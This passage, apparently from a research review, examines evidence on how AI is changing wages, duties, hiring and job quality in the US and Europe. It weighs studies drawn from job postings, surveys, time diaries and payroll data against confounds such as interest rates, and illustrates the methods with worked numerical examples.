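Two July 2026 studies of wages that used usage-based scores seem to disagree. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found that average wages in 38 occupations with high AI applicability scores rose by 21.7 percent between 2019 and 2024, and that employment in them grew by 4 percent. They suggest that AI may have been helping these workers more than replacing them.

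Wages rose by about 25 percent in the 35 occupations with the lowest scores, though. The yearly figures also show that the pattern changed after 2022:

| Wage growth | High applicability | Low applicability |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 13% | 4% |
| 2022 to 2024 | 7% | 21% |

Most of the increase in the high-applicability group therefore came before ChatGPT could have affected it. Consumer prices rose about 23 percent between 2019 and 2024, so if these wages are not adjusted for inflation, as seems likely, the group's real pay fell slightly. The 21 percent rise in the other group includes a 13 percent jump in 2023 alone, which seems too large to be a normal pay rise and may come from changes in a few small occupations.

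The asset manager Apollo published the other study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment but a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 in highly exposed occupations. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Given the size of that loss, they seem to mean that pay is about 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, which is a far bigger effect than a 6.7 percent reduction in the rate of wage growth.

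If that were right, it would be an important example of jobs getting worse while employment figures stay the same. But the estimate relies on the kind of data that gave Yin and Ogut unstable results. The estimated decline is also largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, with no significant effect for the highest earners, which is surprising because the highest earners include many of the heaviest AI users.

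Both studies find slower recent wage growth where AI is more useful, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither can easily rule out another cause that Broady and her co-authors mention, a shortage of workers for manual jobs. If roofers get large raises because builders can't find enough of them, office workers' pay will fall behind even if AI has no effect on it.

### Tracking duties through job postings

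Job postings can show changes within an occupation much sooner than O\*NET, because employers describe the duties each time they hire. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander built free software that matches the text of ads to O\*NET's tasks and also extracts skills and pay. They applied it to 155 million US ads, producing monthly data from 2015 to 2025 by occupation, industry and state. Researchers could use these data to check, for example, whether ads for paralegals mention drafting less often than they used to.

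The software that matches job ads to tasks makes mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, it correctly linked an ad for a barista to preparing and serving drinks, but wrongly added "determine packaging requirements". Such errors matter less in averages over thousands of ads, unless employers change how they write their ads.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used postings to separate changes in which jobs employers advertise from changes in what those jobs involve. They sampled 9.4 million US ads from January 2021 to June 2025, had a language model list the tasks in each, and calculated the ad's exposure to AI. They then grouped the ads by occupation, industry and seniority.

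A simple case has two kinds of job. Half the ads are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for site supervisors, with 0.2, so the average is 0.40. Later, analysts make up only 40 percent of ads, and their exposure has dropped to 0.5 because the ads mention fewer tasks that AI can do. The new average is 0.32, and the fall of 0.08 has three parts:

- The change in the mix of jobs, at the old exposures, contributes −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04.
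- The change in analysts' duties, at the old mix, contributes 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05.
- The interaction of the two contributes −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01.

In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts in the mix of jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline in exposure, changes in duties for 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for the rest. For senior jobs, shifts in the mix accounted for 71 percent. Changes in duties accounted for more of the decline in junior jobs than in senior ones.

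This is some of the best evidence that employers are redesigning jobs as well as hiring for different ones. But average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so part of the decline may come from the end of the technology hiring boom. Employers may also have started writing ads with AI, which could change the wording even if the jobs stayed the same.

As with the CPS question about duties, the change could be for better or worse. Researchers could find out which by also rating the skill needed for the remaining duties, much as Anthropic did for O\*NET tasks.

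Some ads are "ghost postings" for jobs that the employer isn't trying to fill. A firm that leaves an analyst ad online for a year to collect résumés adds a vacancy to every month's count without hiring anyone. The ad also keeps its old description, so it won't reflect any change in the analysts' duties. Researchers can remove ads that stay up unusually long, but this also removes ads for real jobs that are hard to fill.

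Advertised pay is a poor substitute for actual pay. Many ads list no pay or only a wide range, and the person hired may negotiate. The set of ads that include pay also changes, partly because states such as Colorado and California now require many employers to list it. Suppose there are 60 ads for shop jobs that pay $18 an hour and 40 ads for office jobs that pay $40 an hour. If all the shop ads but only 10 of the office ads list pay, the average advertised pay is about $21. If a new law makes the other 30 office employers list pay too, the average rises to about $27, although nobody earns more.

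The biggest gap in job-postings data is changes to the work of people who already have a job. If an employer gives an analyst's forecasting work to AI and the analyst stays, there is no vacancy to advertise. If employers are hiring less, postings will miss a growing share of changes in people's work.

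## Surveys and field studies of the work itself

When AI changes the work of people who keep their jobs, they may be the only ones who can report what changed. Researchers can ask them about their pace, control and use of skills, collect diaries of their day, or watch them at work. British and European workers report using more skill than before but having less say over their work. In Britain, that loss of control began well before generative AI. There is also some, mostly weak, evidence that AI makes work more intense.

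### Three surveys of job quality

The newest survey, Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), found that 41 percent of US workers hold "quality jobs", judged by their finances, workplace culture and safety, chances to develop, voice in decisions, and control over schedule and workload. Gallup surveyed more than 17,000 people, including part-time workers and contractors. Jobs for the Future, which leads the project, dates the responses to early 2026 in its own *The American Job Quality Study* (2026).

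The share was about the same a year earlier, but many people may still have moved between better and worse jobs. More than 11,000 people answered in both years. If 1,000 of them had moved from a quality job to a worse one and another 1,000 had moved the other way, the share would not have changed. Researchers can detect such moves only by surveying the same people again.

Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, based its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* on 36,644 face-to-face interviews with workers across Europe, each lasting about 45 minutes. The survey scores jobs on seven dimensions, including work intensity and a combined measure of skills and discretion. The UK Skills and Employment Survey is smaller but dates back to 1986. Both surveys draw a new sample for each wave, so they can show that jobs in general have changed but not which workers' jobs changed.

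| | American Job Quality Study | European Working Conditions Survey | UK Skills and Employment Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answers | Early 2026 | 2024 | Late 2023 to mid-2024 |
| People surveyed | Over 17,000 | 36,644 in 35 countries | 4,893 in Britain |
| What it asks about AI | How often people use it | Use of generative AI tools | Use of software that has AI |
| Share using AI | 28% at least weekly | 12% in the EU | 24% by mid-2024 |
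| Same people over time | Yes | No | No |

The 28 percent figure comes from Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026). These shares are hard to compare because the questions differ. Henseke, Davies and colleagues note in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that the British questionnaire did not define AI, so some people may have counted much more than chatbots. They found that use rose from 15 to 24 percent in under a year. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, since most 2023 answers came from an online panel and most 2024 answers from home interviews. In another EU survey, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a third of workers used AI for work in 2024–2025, nearly three times Eurofound's figure.

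In the American study, 52 percent of people who use AI at least weekly have quality jobs, compared with 32 percent of those who never use it. Jones (2026) points out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, so the difference does not mean that AI improved their jobs.

Suppose there are 1,000 office workers, of whom 62 percent have quality jobs, and 1,000 manual workers, of whom 22 percent do. If 750 of the office workers and 250 of the manual workers use AI, and it makes no difference to anyone's job, the share of AI users with quality jobs is:

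(750 × 0.62 + 250 × 0.22) ÷ 1,000 = 52 percent

The figure is 32 percent for the other 1,000 people, so the type of work could explain the whole gap. A fairer test would use the 11,000 people who answered twice, comparing those who started using AI between the two rounds with similar people who didn't.

### More skill, less control

Interviewers in Britain ask employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. Answers range from 1 ("not much at all") to 4 ("a great deal"), and an employee whose average rounds to 4 has high "task discretion". In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues found that the share with high discretion fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. With random samples of about 3,000 people, the margin of error for that change would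 be about 2.5 points, so the fall is too large to be sampling error.

It is much less clear that AI contributed to the decline. A significant part of it came before 2017. Between 2017 and 2024 the decline was especially sharp in caring and sales jobs and among associate professionals, and chatbots seem unlikely to have taken decisions away from care workers.

Having a way to raise complaints does not seem to have helped employees much. In 2024, 74 percent of British employees said their employer held meetings where staff could express their views, but only 28 percent thought they could influence decisions affecting their work. In the first round of the American study, Gallup found that 37 percent of employees had at least some influence over the adoption of new technology, while 71 percent thought they should.

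By contrast, Davies, Felstead and colleagues report in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?* that skill requirements in Britain have risen, workers have more chances to learn at work, and their skills match their jobs better. This is good evidence against widespread skill downgrading up to 2024. Eurofound also found that skill use and access to training had improved, but that workers had become less able to apply their own ideas or influence how their group works. Thirty percent of EU workers still said they had more skills than their job needs.

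Eurofound also asked workers about technology in general. In *A new world of work*, 43 percent said it had created new tasks in their job and 31 percent said it had removed some. Eurofound concludes that technology creates more tasks than it removes, but these percentages count workers, not tasks. If four people each gain one task and three people each lose three, more people have gained tasks than lost them, but there are five fewer tasks overall. Like the CPS question about changed duties, Eurofound's question doesn't measure whether the new tasks are better than the old ones.

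### Software that directs, monitors or evaluates workers

AI can also change a job by managing the person who does it, which researchers call "algorithmic management". The most quoted figure is that 90 percent of US firms use it. This comes from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported which of 15 tools their firms used, and a firm counts as a user if it has at least one.

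| Type of tool | What the software does | US | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sets schedules, allocates activities, assigns clients, gives task instructions | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | Tracks completed work, time, speed, location, fatigue, safety, or the content and tone of conversations | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Sets targets, rewards or sanctions performance, keeps a leaderboard | 90% | 35% | 11% |
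| Any of these | | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The tools don't have to use AI. The definition includes software that collects data on workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock could qualify. The 90 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that AI manages people at nine in ten firms.

Many US firms seem to go well beyond time clocks. According to the OECD, 76 percent of US managers said their firm had at least ten of the tools, whereas European firms most often had three to five. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response, highlights that 55 percent of US firms monitor workers' conversations. Oddly, the US figure is about 90 percent for all three types of tool. Perhaps firms buy the tools as a package, or some managers ticked nearly every box.

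Sixty percent of managers who use the tools said the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common concern was that nobody is clearly accountable when the software gets a decision wrong.

As with surveys of AI use, the share of firms using algorithmic management can differ a lot from the share of workers affected. If a company with 100 employees uses scheduling software only for its 15 drivers, its manager will report using it, but only 15 percent of its staff will say it sets their schedules. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that software monitors the performance of 19 percent of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18 percent and sets the hours of 10 percent. The shares are higher in a US survey cited in Davis's *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* (2024), in which over two-thirds of workers said their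 employer monitors them digitally and nearly 40 percent said algorithms assign their tasks or schedules.

Estimates for Europe also vary a lot. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites 42 percent of workers from Eurofound's survey and 51 percent from a Eurobarometer poll. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports about a quarter, from the Joint Research Centre's survey of over 70,000 people. Researchers probably differ in which tools they include and how much influence the software must have to count.

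Eurofound found that employees managed by software report heavier workloads, more time pressure and more job strain. Monitoring had the most consistent links to poor health and well-being. People who were both monitored and under strain were more exhausted than either factor alone would predict. But employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as call center work, and interviewing people only once can't show whether the monitoring or the job itself caused the harm.

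#### Splitting jobs inside a firm

In these surveys, the closest measure of task fragmentation inside firms is the use of software to allocate work. Suppose an insurance clerk used to handle eight claims a day, each from the first phone call to payment. Software now sends the clerk 60 steps a day, each from a different claim. The clerk's title, hours and salary are the same, but the clerk no longer handles any claim from start to finish.

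The clerk and a repair technician would both tell an interviewer that software allocates their tasks, even if the technician's software, unlike the clerk's, sends them to one complete job after another. Eurofound found that automated allocation was the strongest predictor of tasks being added or removed and the weakest predictor of strain, which suggests that workers who answer "yes" include people in both good and bad arrangements. Asking whether people usually do a piece of work from start to finish would distinguish the clerk from the technician.

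### Longer days and busier ones

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI lengthens the working day. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals, and covers diaries from about 124,000 people outside the technology sector between 2004 and 2023. After ChatGPT's release, work time rose by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 25th.

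This seems too large to come from chatbot use. The data cover only the first 13 months after ChatGPT's release, when many people in exposed jobs had not yet used AI at work. If AI use was 25 percentage points more common in the more exposed occupation, and only users worked longer, each user would have had to work 15 extra hours a week. Other data show no effect that large. Ahn and Carollo found that the extra hours linked to AI exposure shrank slightly from 2023, and Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records to rule out an average effect above 2 percent, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week.

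Time diaries have an advantage over pay records because they include unpaid evening work at home. Jiang and colleagues also found that hours rose more during the pandemic in jobs that people could do remotely and that were more exposed to AI monitoring. AI might therefore lengthen the working day even for people who never use a chatbot, but another change around the same time, such as the return to offices, could also account for some of the 3.75 hours.

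Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley studied a 200-person US technology company for eight months in 2025. They held 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, design, research and other departments, according to Fortune (2026). Counts, writing for the university, reports that employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes their description of people writing code by hand while AI generated another version, or running several AI agents at once.

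People's jobs became broader, which is the opposite of task fragmentation. The change may still be harmful if they can't keep up the pace. The study shows how work can intensify without managers ordering it, but it covers a single technology firm, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is.

Work can also become more intense without taking longer. According to the trade publication CFOtech US, a report on recorded workday activity found that the average day shortened from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes, while productive time rose 5 percent to 6 hours 36 minutes. Productive time therefore rose from about 71 to 76 percent of the day. Time spent multitasking increased by 12 percent, and the average period of focused work shortened by 9 percent. In a before-and-after comparison, email activity doubled when people adopted AI, but people may also turn to AI because their workload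 is growing.

Frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, and most report no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). At organizations that have introduced AI, 65 percent of employees told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. In another Gallup survey, 24 percent said AI adoption had improved workplace culture, and 25 percent said adoption had made it worse.

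Henseke and colleagues found that AI use was more common in British jobs where people work at very high speed and to tight deadlines. As with monitoring, it isn't clear whether the AI use or the intense work came first. Over 15 years, Eurofound's scores for work intensity improved for men and worsened for women. That difference is hard to explain by AI, because men use it more.

### From making things to checking them

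Workers can save time with AI and still spend hours each week supervising it. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of recent users said AI had saved them one or two hours on their tasks. The Miami Herald reports a different survey in which most employees spent more than six hours a week correcting AI tools, supervising them, and gathering the files they needed.

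Both results can be true. Suppose an analyst takes five hours to write a market report. With AI, the analyst spends one hour collecting documents and two hours checking the draft. This saves two hours, but the remaining three go to supervision instead of writing. Whether the job is now better depends on how much the analyst liked writing and what they do with the two hours saved.

People may also lose skills they no longer practice. Job quality surveys are poorly suited to detecting this because they measure which skills a job uses, not what a worker can do without help. Output records can miss it too. Suppose an editor finds 85 of 100 errors alone and 95 with AI, and a year later still finds 95 with AI but only 75 alone. The employer sees steady performance until the software fails or misses something unusual.

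To measure skill loss from AI use, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI, both before they start using it and months later, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Otherwise they might mistake a harder test, or ordinary forgetting, for an effect of AI.

### A translator who now corrects machine output

Translation is a good example because software takes over the skilled part of the job, turning one language into another. Freelance platforms have recorded fewer translation contracts since ChatGPT's release, but they don't record how the remaining work has changed. In a hypothetical case, an agency that used to pay a translator 12 cents a word to translate original texts now pays 6 cents a word to correct machine translations.

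| | Translating | Correcting a good draft | Correcting a poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per word | $0.12 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Words per hour | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Pay per hour | $48 | $54 | $30 |
| Words needed to earn $288 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Hours needed to earn $288 | 6 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

A translator paid half the rate per word has to work twice as fast, at 800 words an hour, to earn the same hourly pay. Whether that is possible depends mostly on the quality of the draft, which is produced by software the agency chooses. Hourly pay rises by 13 percent with good drafts and falls by 38 percent with poor ones, but a record of per-word rates would show a 50 percent cut in both cases.

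The work also becomes less varied. The translator used to research the subject, choose a tone and solve problems such as puns, and now checks pairs of sentences for mistakes. Some translators may be glad not to translate a dull instruction manual from scratch, but with a novel or an advertisement they lose the work that drew many of them to the job.

The British questions about task discretion can capture the loss of control. Suppose the translator used to answer 3 for how hard they work, 3 for which tasks they do, 4 for how they do them and 4 for quality standards. The average of 3.5 rounds up to high discretion. Now the software picks the first wording and the agency wants only serious errors fixed, so the last two answers drop to 2 and 3. The average falls to 2.75 and the translator leaves the high-discretion group. But a one-point drop in a single answer would also have moved the translator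 out of that group, so the decline from 44 to 34 percent in Britain doesn't measure how much control people lost.

In Eurofound's survey, the translator would say that technology had both created and removed tasks. They might report no change in their skills, since spotting a mistranslation still requires knowing both languages. Skill downgrading would show up only if interviewers also asked how much of the day the translator spent using that knowledge.

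### Changes that workers don't report

People can't report AI they don't know about. KIRO 7, a Seattle broadcaster, describes a survey in which 21 percent of employees weren't sure whether their employer had introduced AI. If a manager emails a rota that software wrote, staff may think the manager wrote it. Eurofound's figure of 10 percent for automated scheduling is therefore probably too low.

Workers' expectations also change. A call center worker hired in 2026 may never have had a job without software monitoring calls, and may report a fair amount of control. A colleague who has worked there since 2015 might report little control in the same job. As longer-serving staff leave, reported control could rise even if nothing improves. Questions about specific events, such as how often people work to tight deadlines, are less affected by this than questions about satisfaction.

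Surveys of current staff also omit people who were unhappy enough to leave. Suppose 60 of 100 support agents are satisfied, and 20 of them become dissatisfied after the employer introduces AI, leaving 40 satisfied. If 35 of the dissatisfied agents then quit, 40 of the remaining 65 are satisfied, or 62 percent. Measured satisfaction has risen by about 2 points, even though the job got worse for a fifth of the original staff. This could plausibly happen, since the American study found that 15 percent of people without quality jobs had changed employer a year later, compared with 8 percent of people with quality jobs.

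Gallup's surveys are frequent enough to detect a sudden change in mood. *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) reports that fewer employees feel clear about what their employer expects of them or cared about at work. Poorly managed AI could have contributed to the decline, but a national figure can't show whether it did.

The more detailed surveys are too infrequent to show when a decline began. Britain's last two waves were in 2017 and 2024, and Eurofound's trend figures go from 2015 to 2024, so a decline that began in 2018 looks the same as one that began with ChatGPT. The latest wave of each also predates most workplace use of AI agents. The American study is annual, but it began in 2025, too late to record what jobs were like before generative AI.

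## Separating AI from other causes

Pay, hours and hiring change for many reasons, and nobody can observe today's labor market without AI. Most researchers therefore use jobs less exposed to AI to estimate what would have happened without it. They measure how much an outcome changed in more and less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and treat the difference between the two changes as a possible effect of AI. This works only if nothing else affected the more exposed jobs more strongly, but several other changes in 2022 probably affected them that way.

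### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

Suppose starting pay rises from $1,000 to $1,020 a week in exposed occupations between 2022 and 2024, and from $700 to $742 in less exposed ones. Exposed workers got a 2 percent raise, which doesn't look like harm, but the others got 6 percent. The estimated effect is:

2 − 6 = −4 percentage points

Economists call this method "difference-in-differences". The estimate is right only if pay in exposed occupations would also have risen by 6 percent without AI. If higher interest rates alone would have held the rise to 3 percent, AI's effect is −1 percentage point. If exposed pay would have risen by 8 percent without AI, the effect is −6 points.

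Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If pay in exposed jobs had also lagged by 4 points in the two years before ChatGPT, another 4-point lag afterward would be poor evidence of an AI effect. Passing the check supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because something else can start to affect exposed jobs just as AI arrives. Brookings notes that occupations also differ, for example, in how tariffs affect them and how much they rely on immigrant workers.

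Employers' own explanations do not help much, because a chief executive has an incentive to attribute a hiring freeze to AI rather than admit that the company overhired after the pandemic.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, examined 238 million US job ads collected by the data company Lightcast. Ads for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in whether AI caused the decline, but the timing doesn't depend on their judgment.

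They also doubt that employers could have reacted to ChatGPT as fast as the payroll data imply. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 25 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 100 to 75. The group aged 26 to 29 stays at 100, because last year's 25-year-olds replace those who turn 30.

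A temporary hiring freeze explains a sudden drop better than a growing one. If employers went back to hiring twenty-five 22-year-olds a year, the young group would stay at 75 for three more years and then return to 100. A freeze that lasted only from spring 2022 to spring 2023 would leave a flat gap until 2027. The gap in the payroll data was still widening in June 2026, so hiring of young people in exposed occupations must have stayed weak, whatever the reason.

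*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses three datasets to test when AI-exposed jobs began to deteriorate. It uses the first, monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025, to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. That chance is normally much lower in exposed occupations. The difference began to narrow in early 2022, and in some later quarters it disappeared. After ChatGPT's release, the chance in exposed occupations leveled off nationally, though it kept rising for computer workers in a few states, including California and Washington.

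Unemployment claims are a poor guide to job quality because they leave out people who go straight into a worse job, and many new graduates can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to see which graduates got AI-exposed jobs. The classes of 2021 and 2022 started fewer of the most exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. The 2021 and 2022 classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem wasn't limited to AI-exposed jobs.

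The third dataset, 3 million course syllabi, measures how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster than others and earned slightly more in highly exposed occupations. This is some evidence that AI has not made such skills worthless, although more able students may choose these courses. But in the same analysis, the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job was about 70 percent smaller after the release, which is consistent with an AI effect.

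The decline is hard to attribute to GitHub's Copilot, an earlier AI tool that became generally available in June 2022, because Copilot completes computer code and the risk also rose for office staff and engineers. Employers might instead have cut hiring because they expected better AI soon, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that provides evidence against this. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans.

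The early start is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT began the decline, but AI could still have prolonged or worsened it later.

### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as ads for jobs exposed to AI peaked. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand, and Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Ads for exposed jobs also fell more than other job ads in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

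Frank and colleagues found that the change in unemployment risk closely followed the interest rate. When they left the rate out of their model, they estimated that exposed occupations did significantly worse after ChatGPT's release. When they let the rate affect exposed occupations differently from others, that effect was no longer significant.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Their estimates of rate sensitivity come from a 2020 study. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study for its finding that rate rises hurt workers whose tasks are easily automated. Both readings can be right if "easily automated" in 2020 meant routine work rather than the writing and coding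 that language models do. Neither side has estimates for young workers alone.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the employment gap for young workers kept widening through mid-2026. If interest rates were the whole explanation, the gap should have stopped growing some time after they peaked. The gap also remained when the economists adjusted for each occupation's exposure to rate increases.

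However, they accept part of the timing objection. When they adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, young workers in exposed occupations did not fall significantly behind until 2024. Other causes therefore probably account for much of the earlier decline. A 2024 start also fits better with how slowly companies adopt software. But in the August revision, these adjusted estimates became more sensitive to the choice of model, so the later date is also uncertain.

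### The technology boom and remote work

Technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic and then cut back. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 may have made the cuts worse by requiring companies to spread the deduction for research costs, including programmers' salaries, over five years. Frank and colleagues mention this effect only as a hypothesis.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the technology boom does not fully explain it.

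Researchers can also compare jobs within the same industry. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, does this for Texas, using Lightcast ads and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. When occupations differed by 10 percentage points in the share of tasks AI can automate, ads for the more exposed ones had fallen 5 percent relative to the others by the end of 2023, and about 8 percent by early 2025. From this, Dodini and Smith calculate that AI reduced the total number of online job ads in Texas by 2.6 percent in 2025.

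A slump across the whole technology industry can't produce this result, because it would affect every occupation in that industry, but a slump in one occupation could. Banks and retailers also hired many programmers during the boom and may have needed fewer afterward. Dodini and Smith also measure changes from ChatGPT's release, so they may attribute to AI some of a decline that had already begun in the spring.

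In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (September 2026), Smith concluded that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Texas education and wage records suggest that this drop in demand has affected recent graduates' employment and pay, according to Dodini and Smith. "Plays a role" seems a fair description, since interest rates and the end of the boom could still have mattered more.

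Remote work is harder to separate from AI. Work that someone can do entirely on a computer is easy to do from home and often easy to give to a language model. Managers may also prefer experienced staff for remote teams because beginners need more help. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after they adjust for remote work, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among young graduates in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

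### More graduates and fewer openings

Raderman, in a guest post for the think tank Employ America, points out that recent graduates have generally had higher unemployment than the rest of the labor force since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. One reason may be that colleges are producing more graduates, especially in computer science.

A larger supply of graduates should lower their pay and leave more of them without suitable jobs, but employers should still hire more of them. In the payroll data, the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent. A larger supply alone can't explain that decline, though it could explain part of the fall in exposed graduates' starting pay.

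Raderman also compared unemployment by major in 2023 with the average for 2017 and 2018. It had risen in computer science but fallen in mathematics and accounting, which are also highly exposed to AI. This is a reasonable test, but 2023 is too early to learn much about AI's effects.

The comparison removes the effect of a general slowdown in hiring unless exposed employers cut back more than others, as they did in early 2020. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to the fall in overall job openings. Demand for AI-related jobs accounted for a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among new graduates. The two overlap, however, since any vacancy that an employer drops because of AI also reduces overall openings.

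The Economic Policy Institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young people. On its scale of exposure to AI, where zero is the average occupation, young graduates score 1.00 and young people without a degree score −0.61. If AI were the cause, unemployment should have risen more among graduates, but it rose by similar amounts in both groups.

This argument has two problems. Young people without degrees are also exposed to AI, since 11.8 percent of them work in office and administrative support, compared with 9.9 percent of young graduates. And graduates who settle for lower-level jobs can push less educated workers into unemployment, which would make the two rates rise together.

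EPI also notes that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupation groups that have grown since 2023. That figure includes the one in eight graduates who work in services, the fastest-growing group. Growth in services may be good for employment, but it offers little reassurance about the quality of graduates' jobs.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

Researchers can compare employment with its own past trend instead of comparing groups of workers. RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The gap comes from people employers never hired, not from layoffs, and the researchers who made the estimate suggest AI as a possible cause.

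The size of such a gap depends heavily on the trend. In this invented example, a country had 50 million white-collar jobs in 2019 and has 52.1 million in 2026:

| Assumed growth per year | Jobs expected in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 54.4 million | 2.3 million |
| 1.0% | 53.6 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.8% | 52.9 million | 0.8 million |
| 0.6% | 52.1 million | Almost none |

A difference of 0.4 percentage points in assumed growth is enough to remove the whole 1.5 million. The choice of starting year can easily make that much difference. Growth measured from 2010 includes the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, when employers could hire from a large pool of unemployed people. They couldn't have kept hiring at that rate indefinitely, especially as the population aged.

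The real figures are also sensitive to the choice of baseline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which is the shortfall if employment would otherwise have stayed flat. But April 2023 is a problematic starting point because it came soon after the hiring boom. A shortage of workers can't fully explain the decline, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

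Some people whom white-collar employers didn't hire are presumably among the 4.4 million, in jobs that may use less of their skill. Even an accurate count of missing jobs wouldn't distinguish them from people who are unemployed or still studying.

### When displaced workers join the comparison group

Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs can also understate AI's effect on job quality, because displaced workers move between the two groups. A programmer who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant instead joins the less exposed group. The programmer also competes with other restaurant workers, which may hold down their pay or hours. If pay falls by 5 percent in exposed jobs and this competition lowers it by 2 percent in the others, the comparison gives an estimated drop of only 3 percentage points and leaves out the loss in the less exposed jobs.

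When workers move from exposed occupations to others, comparing the two groups overstates the loss of employment. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and ten move from exposed occupations to the others. Exposed employment is now 90 and other employment 110, a gap of 18 percent, yet nobody is out of work. In the payroll data, young workers' employment fell 11 percent in exposed occupations and rose 10 percent in the others, so some of that gap may be due to young people taking other jobs.

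*Graduating into Disruption* classifies graduates by major, which avoids much of what Hill calls the "unintentional barista problem". Hill says too many studies of occupations miss this problem. Classifying by major doesn't remove competition between majors, however. If a computer science graduate takes a job that a history graduate would have got, the harm appears in the less exposed group.

Comparing whole cities would keep both graduates in the same group. But cities differ in many other ways, and people move between them.

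### When average pay rises because juniors are missing

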